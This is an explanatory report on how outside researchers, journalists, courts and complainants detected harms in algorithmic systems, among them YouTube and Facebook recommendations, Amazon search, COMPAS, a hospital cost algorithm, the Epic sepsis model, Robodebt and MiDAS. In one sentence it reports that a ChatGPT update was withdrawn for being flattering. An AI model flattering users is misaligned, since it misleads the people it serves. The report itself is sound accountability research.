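By 31 May 2021, 37,380 people had installed Mozilla's RegretsReporter browser extension, but only 1,662 of them had reported anything, sending 3,362 reports in total. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (July 2021) highlighted that 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. That figure means little by itself, because YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of viewing time. The regret rates are more informative, at 13.9 per 10,000 videos that volunteers reached through recommendations and 9.6 per 10,000 that they reached through search. Even this gap may partly reflect people searching for things they already want.

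Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Research assistants at the University of Exeter then checked a third of the reports against YouTube's own rules, and judged that about 12% of the videos should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended. Most regrets therefore concerned videos that volunteers disliked but YouTube's rules allowed. YouTube's published rate for views of rule-breaking videos, 17 in 10,000, was similar to Mozilla's regret rate, which Mozilla saw as some support for its measure. But if only about 12% of the regretted videos came close to breaking the rules, the two rates mostly measure different things.

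YouTube's own removals provided better evidence. By 1 June 2021, 189 of the videos that YouTube had recommended and volunteers had reported were no longer on the site. They had been up for an average of five months when the volunteers reported them, and had collected 160 million views in total. Some had broken YouTube's rules, but others came down for copyright reasons or because the uploader withdrew them, and YouTube gave no reason in nearly 40% of cases.

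Mozilla's next study, *Does This Button Work?* (September 2022), avoided much of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. In a randomised experiment, 22,722 people used a new version of the extension to test whether buttons such as "Not interested" prevent unwanted recommendations. For a control group, the button did nothing, according to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*. The researchers rated the similarity of 40,000 pairs of videos to judge whether YouTube kept recommending videos like those people had rejected. The real buttons had a small effect, but most unwanted videos still got through. Because both groups were volunteers, volunteering can't explain a difference between them, though the effect might be different for other users.

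### Citizen Browser and a broken promise

In October 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress under oath that the company had stopped recommending political groups. Facebook's internal research had suggested that these recommendations steered people toward extremist content. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021), published on 19 January, used the panel to show that the recommendations had continued throughout December. Twelve of the 100 groups that Facebook recommended most often to panelists were political. Among the groups it recommended most often to Trump voters, almost a quarter were political. Some of the groups contained calls for violence against officials.

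The reporters decided which groups were political, and some of their choices are debatable. Their list for Biden voters included a group about a John Oliver comedy programme. Their classification of "Candace Owens For POTUS, 2024" as political is harder to dispute. Facebook had recommended that group to 19% of the panel's Trump voters.

If the harm is that political groups were still being recommended after the promise to stop, detection took between seven weeks and three and a half months. It was this fast largely because the panel was already running. Reporters who had to recruit 1,900 people after becoming suspicious would have had no data from December.

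The correction also looked quick. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) reports that a Facebook team started investigating on the day the article appeared and declared the problem "mitigated" six days later. The team found that some systems updated their copy of the list of banned groups only every 24 to 48 hours. Facebook also classified each group by its last seven days of posts, so a group that avoided politics for a week dropped off the list and could be recommended again. This daily turnover accounted for almost 90% of the political group recommendations users had seen.

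For a while the recommendations nearly disappeared, both in the panel's data and in Facebook's own. On 27 January Zuckerberg told investors that the company would stop them permanently. But in June 2021, The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) reported that they were back, and that just under a third of 2,315 panelists had received at least one since February. As with ProPublica's repeated purchases of housing adverts, a later check showed that an apparent correction had not held. A standing panel makes such repeat checks easy.

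### Facebook's action against two projects

AlgorithmWatch launched a browser add-on for Instagram, which Facebook owns, on 3 March 2020. For its first study, the team asked 26 volunteers to follow some of 37 professional content creators, so that it could compare what the creators posted with what reached the volunteers. Kayser-Bril reports in *Undress or fail* that 21% of the creators' 1,737 posts showed women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, but such posts made up 30% of what the volunteers saw from those accounts. Facebook called the research flawed and said it ranked posts by each user's interests. Twenty-six people are too few to establish how Instagram treats all users, and a minority of them saw no such skew. The study also can't show whether Instagram's ranking favored bare skin in general or responded to what earlier viewers had liked.

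According to AlgorithmWatch, the add-on eventually had about 1,500 users, and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung used their donated data to show that far-right posts appeared higher in timelines.

In September 2020, New York University's Ad Observatory project released Ad Observer, a plug-in that copied the adverts volunteers saw on Facebook. Facebook already had a public archive of political adverts, but adverts that it failed to recognise as political might never enter the archive, and outsiders could find those only in users' feeds. By late October, more than 6,500 people had installed the plug-in. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Promised To Label Political Ads* (2020) reported that the researchers had found unlabelled adverts for Joe Biden on the page of Mitú, a media company. The adverts had begun on 8 October, about two weeks before the report, which makes the detection lag one of the shortest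 in the record.

Facebook wanted both projects to stop. It wrote to the New York team on 16 October 2020 and gave them until 30 November to disable the plug-in and delete the data. In August 2021 it shut down the researchers' accounts. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the Instagram add-on broke its ban on automated data collection, and it spoke of "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch (2021) took this as a threat to sue, decided it couldn't afford a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars, and ended the project on 13 July. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation: "We did not threaten to sue them."

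Facebook defended its action on privacy grounds. Clark (2021), writing for the company in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, argued that the New York plug-in evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected information about people who had never installed it, including usernames and links to profiles. He said the team had declined Facebook's offer of a fuller set of advertising data, and he cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Within days, Levine (2021) objected on the agency's behalf in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, telling Zuckerberg that the order allowed for good-faith research and noting that Facebook had since acknowledged that the order did not require its action.

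Some of the privacy concern was reasonable, and The Markup built its redaction software because of it. AlgorithmWatch addressed it by deleting other people's data as soon as it reached the server and letting anyone inspect the code. The offer of alternative data is less convincing, because data in which Facebook has already decided which adverts are political can't easily reveal the ones it misclassified. Platforms also make mistakes in the data they supply. Facebook gave incomplete data to academics in the Social Science One project, and the error was discovered only when a professor compared the data with one of the company's own reports.

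The Markup's *Facebook Rolls Out News Feed Change That Blocks Watchdogs from Gathering Data* (2021) mentions that episode but is mainly about a less direct obstacle. In September 2021 Facebook added junk text to the code that helps blind people's screen readers interpret a page. Ad Observer used that code to recognise adverts, and Citizen Browser used it to find the personal details it had to remove. Both projects collected less data until they adapted, which Ad Observer's team soon did. Facebook denied that the change was meant to block researchers. Outsiders couldn't prove otherwise, but a similar change in 2019 had stopped ProPublica, Mozilla and a British group from collecting adverts.

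### TikTok feeds in the 2025 German election

Before Germany's election in February 2025, 681 TikTok users donated their "For You" feeds and told researchers how they intended to vote. The University of Zurich's *Political content on tiktok* (2025) reports that the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, working with two newspapers and two research institutions, analysed the feeds and found that left-wing influencers had gained reach. Most of the donors said they voted for the Greens or the Left. Feeds tailored to such people would contain many left-wing videos, so the donations are poor evidence of how much left-wing content the average German saw. They are better evidence of how that amount changed during the campaign, provided the donors' tastes stayed the same. The sample was also likely to miss rare harms, with a 7% chance of including anyone affected by a harm that reaches 1 user in 10,000.

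### Users' own tests and pooled reports

Users sometimes test a system themselves, without researchers. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture containing both Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell, and Twitter's automatic cropping cut Obama out of the preview. One picture is weak evidence, because the software might have reacted to a tie or a bright background. But the post spread widely, and anyone with an account could try other pictures. Twitter deactivated the cropping algorithm, and later analysis found that it did favour some skin tones. This worked in large part because checking took a minute and needed no data from the company. A person who suspects that a bank's software refused them a loan can't rerun the decision with a different applicant.

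Software can make such tests more systematic. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes a tool for checking Perspective API, a program that websites use to score comments for toxicity. After a user rates about 20 comments, the tool predicts how that person would rate thousands more and highlights where Perspective's scores differ. Seventeen people without technical training found the problems that experts had already identified, and some new ones, such as Perspective flagging slurs that the insulted group had reclaimed.

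*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make this kind of discovery routine. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience, and an administrator would pool the reports and act when a pattern emerged. The proposal, which dates from 2025, is modelled on the US system for reporting ill effects after vaccination. A single report of heart inflammation after a vaccine doesn't prove that the vaccine caused it, but officials investigate if such reports become more frequent than the normal rate would predict. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the US database of complaints about banks, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. They know of no enforcement action that has come from patterns in that database.

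The volunteer problem is severe in pooled reports, because the number of reports depends on how ready people are to complain as well as on how often they are harmed. One remedy is to assume a limit on how far readiness can vary. If one group sends five times as many reports per person as another and is at most twice as ready to complain, it must suffer at least two and a half times as much harm per person. RegretsReporter, which Dai and colleagues cite as a precedent, shows how hard this test is to pass. Its volunteers reported regretting 17.5 of every 10,000 videos in countries where English is not the main language and 11.0 where it is. If the first group was 60% readier to click the button, that would explain the entire gap.

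It also matters who runs the reporting scheme. A company that collects reports about its own product knows when it changed the software and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the reports without anyone outside knowing. A charity or regulator could publish the pattern and put pressure on the company, but would have little evidence beyond the reports themselves. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. People do report faults on social media, but haphazardly. OpenAI withdrew a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, about a week after release, once complaints had spread online. They spread partly because the replies were funny enough to share, which will not be true of a fault that affects a few people in ways they would rather keep private.

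## Scraping, public records and customers' data

Some evidence of harm is in data that the operator doesn't fully control. An online shop has to publish its search results. A county that buys scoring software keeps the scores in its files, and a hospital that buys a prediction model also keeps records of how its patients fared. Outsiders who obtain such data don't have to recruit volunteers and can sometimes study everyone a system scored instead of a sample. But they can't tell from a copied web page who else saw it, or from a file of scores how the software calculated them.

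### Amazon's search results

In 2019 Amazon told Congress that its search results do not take into account whether a product is one of its own brands. The Markup tested this with a scraping audit, described in *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021). On 21 January 2021, a script ran 11,342 popular searches without logging in and saved a screenshot and the source code of the first page of results for each.

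Recognising Amazon's brands was harder, because names like Goodthreads and Happy Belly don't indicate the owner and Amazon doesn't publish a complete list. The reporters found an undocumented interface that returned Amazon's "our brands" products for any search. They combined it with two other sources and identified 137,428 products, fewer than the roughly 158,000 Amazon had reported to Congress.

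Amazon's own brands, or brands that sell only on Amazon, appeared on the first page of results in 3,492 searches. Advertisers had bought the top spot in 59.7% of these. Amazon's products held it in 19.5%, although they made up only 5.8% of the products listed. Competing brands held it in 20.8%, although they made up 76.9% of the products listed. Relative to their share of the listings, Amazon's products came first about 12 times as often as competing brands' products.

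The Markup tested whether Amazon's products came first because they were better or more popular. It took 1,415 pairs, each made up of the first and second unpaid listings on a page, and trained a model to predict which one Amazon had put first. Using seven pieces of information, including star ratings, numbers of reviews and whether a product was Amazon's, the model was right 73.2% of the time. Leaving out whether a product was Amazon's lowered this to 63.5%, a much larger drop than leaving out any other piece of information. Using only whether a product was Amazon's, the model was right 70.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

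Amazon didn't dispute the data. It said that listings labelled "featured from our brands", which made up about 84% of the Amazon products in the top spot, were "merchandising placements" and not search results. Unlabelled Amazon products came first in only about 3% of searches. But the labelled products appeared in a grid identified in Amazon's code as search results. The code also marked them as sponsored, a mark that shoppers could not see. In a survey that The Markup commissioned, 17% of Americans expected the first unsponsored result to be an Amazon brand. Amazon's distinction may explain how it could defend its statement to Congress, but it would not have helped many shoppers.

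The scrape couldn't show why Amazon ranked products as it did. The Markup had no figures for returns or actual sales, and it left out price because package sizes varied. It also couldn't count the shoppers who saw each page, and results for logged-in customers may have differed.

Scraping also cannot detect a practice that ended before the data was collected. In The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better Rated Products* (2021), a former Amazon manager said that employees used to copy a competitor's search ranking onto a new Amazon product, a tactic they called "search seeding". He said that Amazon had banned it by the time he left in 2016, so a scrape in 2021 could not have found it.

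ProPublica reported in June 2020 that Amazon reserved the top spot for its own brands in results for dozens of search terms. That is the detection date, since The Markup did not publish its study until 14 October 2021. Amazon had sold its own brands since at least 2007, so the detection lag could be up to about 13 years. After the 2021 articles, members of the House Judiciary Committee wrote that Amazon "may have lied to Congress" and asked the Justice Department to investigate, according to The Markup (2022). Amazon denied favouring its brands, so it admitted no fault to correct.

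### COMPAS and Broward County's records

Courts don't publish defendants' risk scores, but a public body may have to release them on request. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, mainly to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. It scored each defendant from 1 to 10 on the risk of committing another crime. ProPublica chose Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. It asked the sheriff's office for the scores and received those of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014.

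The scores alone couldn't show whether the predictions were right. ProPublica's reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 matches, they found errors in 3.75%. They counted someone as having reoffended if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, and they treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported the results on 23 May 2016:

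| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. After it accounted for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

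Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was biased. It based its argument on the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk label meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Because of this property, called predictive parity, a judge could read the label the same way for both. ProPublica answered that this was how the program's customers saw it, and that a defendant wrongly labelled a future criminal would see it very differently.

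### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

Both sides had calculated correctly, and a short proof shows that their demands generally conflict. For any group of defendants, let

- p = the share who reoffend
- PPV (positive predictive value) = the share of those labelled higher risk who reoffend
- FNR (false negative rate) = the share of reoffenders labelled low risk
- FPR (false positive rate) = the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk

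In a group of N people, the program correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders as higher risk. For each of them, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV other people, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the number of wrongly labelled people by the (1 − p)N who did not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Predictive parity means that both groups have the same PPV. ProPublica's criticism implies that they should also have the same FNR and FPR. But if PPV and FNR are equal and p differs, the formula implies that the FPRs differ too, unless the program never labels a non-reoffender as higher risk. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2016, within months of ProPublica's article.

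In Broward, p/(1 − p) was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had had its overall PPV of 61% and FNR of 37% in both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That gap is roughly three-quarters of the one ProPublica found, and it would appear in any equally accurate program that satisfied Northpointe's measure and missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups.

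The proof doesn't establish which errors matter more, and it takes p as given. These records count arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in p is unfair, and the same records can't be used to measure how large that part is.

ProPublica also mistakenly kept some recent defendants who had reoffended while dropping equally recent ones who had not, because it could not follow them for two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the measured two-year reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted the positive predictive value but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still held. Outsiders could find the error because ProPublica had published its data, which Northpointe had also reanalysed for its reply.

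Broward was using COMPAS by 2010, when researchers at Florida State University tested its predictions there. The earliest scores in ProPublica's data date from 2013, so detection took more than three years, and possibly six or more. Some delay was unavoidable, because nobody can check a two-year prediction until two years have passed. But few people had looked for racial bias in such tools. A researcher who reviewed studies of them up to 2013 told ProPublica that she had found no substantial set of US studies on the question.

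### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Disputes about bias can remain unresolved when arrests are the only record of what people did. Hospitals have better records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used one hospital's data to study a commercial program that picked out patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. Programs of this type affected millions of people in the United States. The hospital's files contained each patient's score, test results and diagnoses, so the team could compare the score with how ill the patient was.

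Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. This happened because the program predicted the cost of future care, which its designers had used as a stand-in for illness. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person as needing less help.

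A vendor that tested the program only against costs would have found it accurate for both groups. Obermeyer's team could detect the disparity because the hospital had measures of health that didn't depend on spending. They estimated that removing it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The patient data covered 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared on 25 October 2019, so detection took almost six years or longer. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed the problem. In an experiment with the researchers, it cut the bias by 84% by predicting health as well as cost. The experiment shows that the manufacturer could easily have corrected the program, but it doesn't give a date on which hospitals received a corrected version.

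### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital records also showed that a model for predicting sepsis worked badly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018 to alert staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores against outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital over ten months in 2018 and 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, according to a summary by the NHLBI, a US government health-research institute. About one alert in eight was therefore right. The model still caught more cases than random alerts at the same rate would have, 33% instead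 of 18%.

Epic had reported better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which don't show precisely when sepsis begins. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) identifies another possible cause, the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert after that point can count as a correct prediction without telling the doctor anything new.

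The Michigan study appeared in June 2021, about three years after the model's release. Epic released a second version 17 months later, in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. But each hospital had to install the new version, and more than 100 health organisations were still using the original in August 2025. The University of Michigan used the original for live alerts until it adopted the second version, apparently in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their results.

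Outsiders took even longer to test the replacement at several health systems. In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published results from 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The replacement performed better than the original at every site. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 out of 100 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Georgia.

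That variation is the main weakness of evidence from one customer. A hospital can show that a model fails on its own patients, but the model may do better or worse elsewhere. The evidence also depends on the customer being willing to look for failures and publish what it finds. Because the hospital operated the model, its researchers were not strictly outsiders, unlike ProPublica's reporters, but they were independent of the company that built it.

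### The closing of research interfaces

Studies of social media have often relied on platforms' official interfaces for outside programs. These are quicker and more reliable than scraping, and can supply data from years back. But the platform decides which data to provide, at what price and to whom.

Twitter began offering academics free access to its full archive of public posts in January 2021. In February 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership, the company announced that it would end free access, and researchers lost theirs over the following months. Large amounts of data then cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, far more than most researchers could afford.

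CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see which were spreading. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024. Academics and non-profit researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but most news organisations cannot, even though journalists are often the first to detect harms.

Both interfaces showed what people posted and how far it spread, but not whose feed a post had appeared in, or why. Other tools can partly replace them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used Brandwatch, a commercial analytics service, to check Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen after he took over Twitter in late October 2022. On 10 November it reported that hateful language had increased in the week in question. For a report in February 2023, it scraped posts from ten accounts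 that Twitter had banned and then restored, and estimated that the accounts could earn the company up to $19 million a year from advertising. Researchers have since scraped X, as Twitter is now called, to study images made by its chatbot, Grok.

### US law on scraping

The EU gives some researchers a right to platforms' publicly accessible data, but the United States does not. US researchers have worried most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The US government interpreted it as covering anyone who broke a website's terms of service. In June 2016, Sandvig, whose 2014 paper had warned about computer-misuse law, challenged that interpretation with other academics and a media organisation. They wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fictitious applicants, which the sites' terms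 prohibited.

In March 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and dismissed the case because the plaintiffs no longer needed protection. They still appealed, because one judge's opinion did not stop the government from prosecuting them, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*. In June 2021 the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*, about a police officer who had searched an official database for an improper purpose. The Court held that the act doesn't cover people who misuse information they are entitled to access, but left open whether a contract alone, without a technical barrier, can make access unauthorised. The Sandvig plaintiffs regarded the decision as a victory and dropped their appeal.

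An appeals court reached a similar result for public pages in April 2022, in a case about hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles. The court held that copying public pages doesn't break the hacking law, as Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Scraping Public Data Off A Website Does Not* (2022) reports. But later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ settled.

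Contract law is therefore now the larger threat to researchers. On 31 July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), arguing that the group's scraping had broken X's terms of service and that its reports had cost X at least tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, 2024).

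He dismissed the contract claim on narrower grounds than that sentence suggests. Under California law, a company can recover only losses that were foreseeable when the parties made the contract. CCDH had accepted the terms in 2019, when nobody could have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter and restore banned accounts, or that advertisers would leave after reading a report about it. X also conceded that it would have lost no advertising if CCDH had scraped the posts and published nothing. Because X had no recoverable damages, the judge never decided whether it may ban scraping for research.

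A company could try to avoid that problem by setting the damages in advance. In November 2024 X changed its terms to demand $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses without permission in a day. X may still be unable to enforce such terms. In May 2024 another judge dismissed its contract and tort claims against a company that sells scraped data (*X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd.*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). He held that X could not use state law to control the copying of public posts that belong to its users, because that would conflict with federal copyright law.

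X appealed against the CCDH ruling, and the appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical, with one questioning the claim for damages and another doubting that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. According to Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, the court has yet to rule. If it upholds the dismissal only because X's claim for damages fails, researchers still won't know whether a website's ban on scraping binds them.

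## Complaints, lawsuits and public inquiries

Researchers can test TikTok with fake accounts, but filing a benefit claim for an invented person would be fraud, and welfare agencies don't publish their decisions for a script to copy. Harms in government systems have mostly come to light through the people who received the decisions. Someone contests a decision, a lawyer or an ombudsman notices that many people have the same complaint, and a court or an inquiry makes the agency explain the rule it used.

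Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system. One was in Arkansas, where software cut disabled people's home care hours under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nobody in the state could tell one recipient why the hours had fallen. Arkansas dropped the software three years later, after a state court invalidated it.

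### Robodebt

To find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared what they had told the Department of Human Services with what their employers had told the tax office. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the employer's figure often covered a whole year. If the recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights.

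Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software averages this over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so it calculates that she failed to report A$13,000 while on benefits and issues a demand to repay benefits.

The department had long compared the two sets of records, but its staff had manually reviewed only about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 notices a week, according to the overview of a later Royal Commission's findings reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

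The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the department's successor. By 2016 people were contesting averaged debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. The first public evidence of a systematic fault came in December 2016, when many accounts of demonstrably wrong debts appeared in the press and on social media. That was just under two years after the pilot began, but only about three months after the mass rollout. Scale probably explains the difference, as the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people by 27 January 2017.

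The scheme then ran for almost three more years, although government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging might not be lawful. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, asked about that advice. Officials replied that the department had since changed the proposal to meet the lawyers' concerns, which was untrue. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer her to prosecutors, because it had too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

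Two lawsuits in 2019 ended the scheme. In the first, the department tried to avoid a ruling by recalculating the claimant's debt from other evidence. It also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and he replied in September that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government then settled the second case and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019, 35 months after the first public evidence, a minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

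The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, started work in August 2022 and obtained more than 958,000 of them. A class action had already paid victims about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Because of new evidence in the documents, the judge set aside the original settlement and approved another, worth a further A$475 million (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). About 125,000 claimants will share the new settlement, SBS reports.

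### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and can reclaim the money later. Until 2019 it often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, so a family could owe tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with high scores.

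In late 2014 Dutch tax officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud. The parents objected one by one. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of them, could compare their files and see that officials had treated the whole group as suspects. On 9 August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the tax administration had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. In March 2017 an internal lawyer had advised in a memo that the parents deserved compensation, but the public did not learn of the memo until October 2020.

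Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then showed that the problem extended far beyond Eindhoven. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, which it had upheld for years. In November an official committee found that the tax administration had been biased against the Eindhoven parents and recommended compensation. A parliamentary inquiry followed in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The government promised each victim at least €30,000. It expected about 26,000 parents to qualify, at a cost of at least €780 million, but later recognised well over 30,000.

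The risk model took longer to come to light. In July 2020, almost three years after the ombudsman's report on the families, the Dutch data protection authority reported that the model had treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Complaints revealed how officials treated parents much sooner than how software had selected some of them, probably because letters demanding repayment didn't include a risk score.

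### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. A local television station began reporting on the system's flaws around the spring of 2015. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the system had accused innocent people and fined them tens of thousands of dollars. Claimants and a trade union sued the agency in federal court in April 2015.

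Michigan changed the system fairly quickly. The fraud decisions that it later reviewed end in August 2015, and that autumn the agency said that employees would start double-checking the computer's findings. The state took longer to admit how many people it had wrongly accused. In December 2016 it reported that 93% of the fraud findings it had reviewed so far were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The full figures came in August 2017, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

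| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 reversed findings, and the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement in 2022. Investigators had handled the cases in the second row, and the agency still reversed almost half of them, so a human check does not necessarily solve the problem.

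The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how often the computer was wrong about the money. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter and the agency had wrongly assumed that the person earned some of them while claiming benefits. Robodebt made nearly the same mistake with annual figures.

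### Which interval was longest

| | Robodebt | Dutch recoveries (Eindhoven families) | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | Early 2015 | Late 2014 | October 2013 |
| First complaints | 2016 or earlier | Late 2014 | No published date |
| First public evidence of a systematic fault | December 2016 | 9 August 2017 | About spring 2015 |
| Official admission | 19 November 2019 | November 2019 | December 2016 |
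| End of the practice | 19 November 2019 | October 2019 | August 2015 |
| Longest interval | Evidence to end, 35 months | Complaints to evidence, about 33 months | Evidence to admission, about 20 months |

The dates in the Dutch column are for the harsh recoveries in one group of cases. Other families had suffered under the same all-or-nothing rule for years, so a column for the rule itself would have a much longer detection lag.

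Publicity did not reliably lead to quick correction. Michigan stopped relying on the computer alone within months of the first news reports, while Australia fought its critics for almost three years. One possible reason is that the Australian government had budgeted for the savings. It expected A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt, most of it from Robodebt itself.

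### Why complaints arrive early but count late

A person who wins an appeal learns only that the agency got one case wrong, which happens often. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of all the unemployment agency's decisions that came before them, so one more reversal would not have shown that a computer was at fault.

A small pile of rulings is far more informative. Suppose an agency normally loses 41% of its appeals, and a lawyer collects 20 rulings on a new system and finds that the agency lost 16. If the new system were no worse than usual, the chance of 16 or more losses would be

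P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.41ᵏ × 0.59²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 16 to 20 ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,300. With ten rulings and eight losses, it would be about 1 in 70. The lawyer would have to collect every ruling she could find, not just her own clients' victories, and people with strong cases may be likelier to appeal. Still, she would need dozens of rulings rather than thousands.

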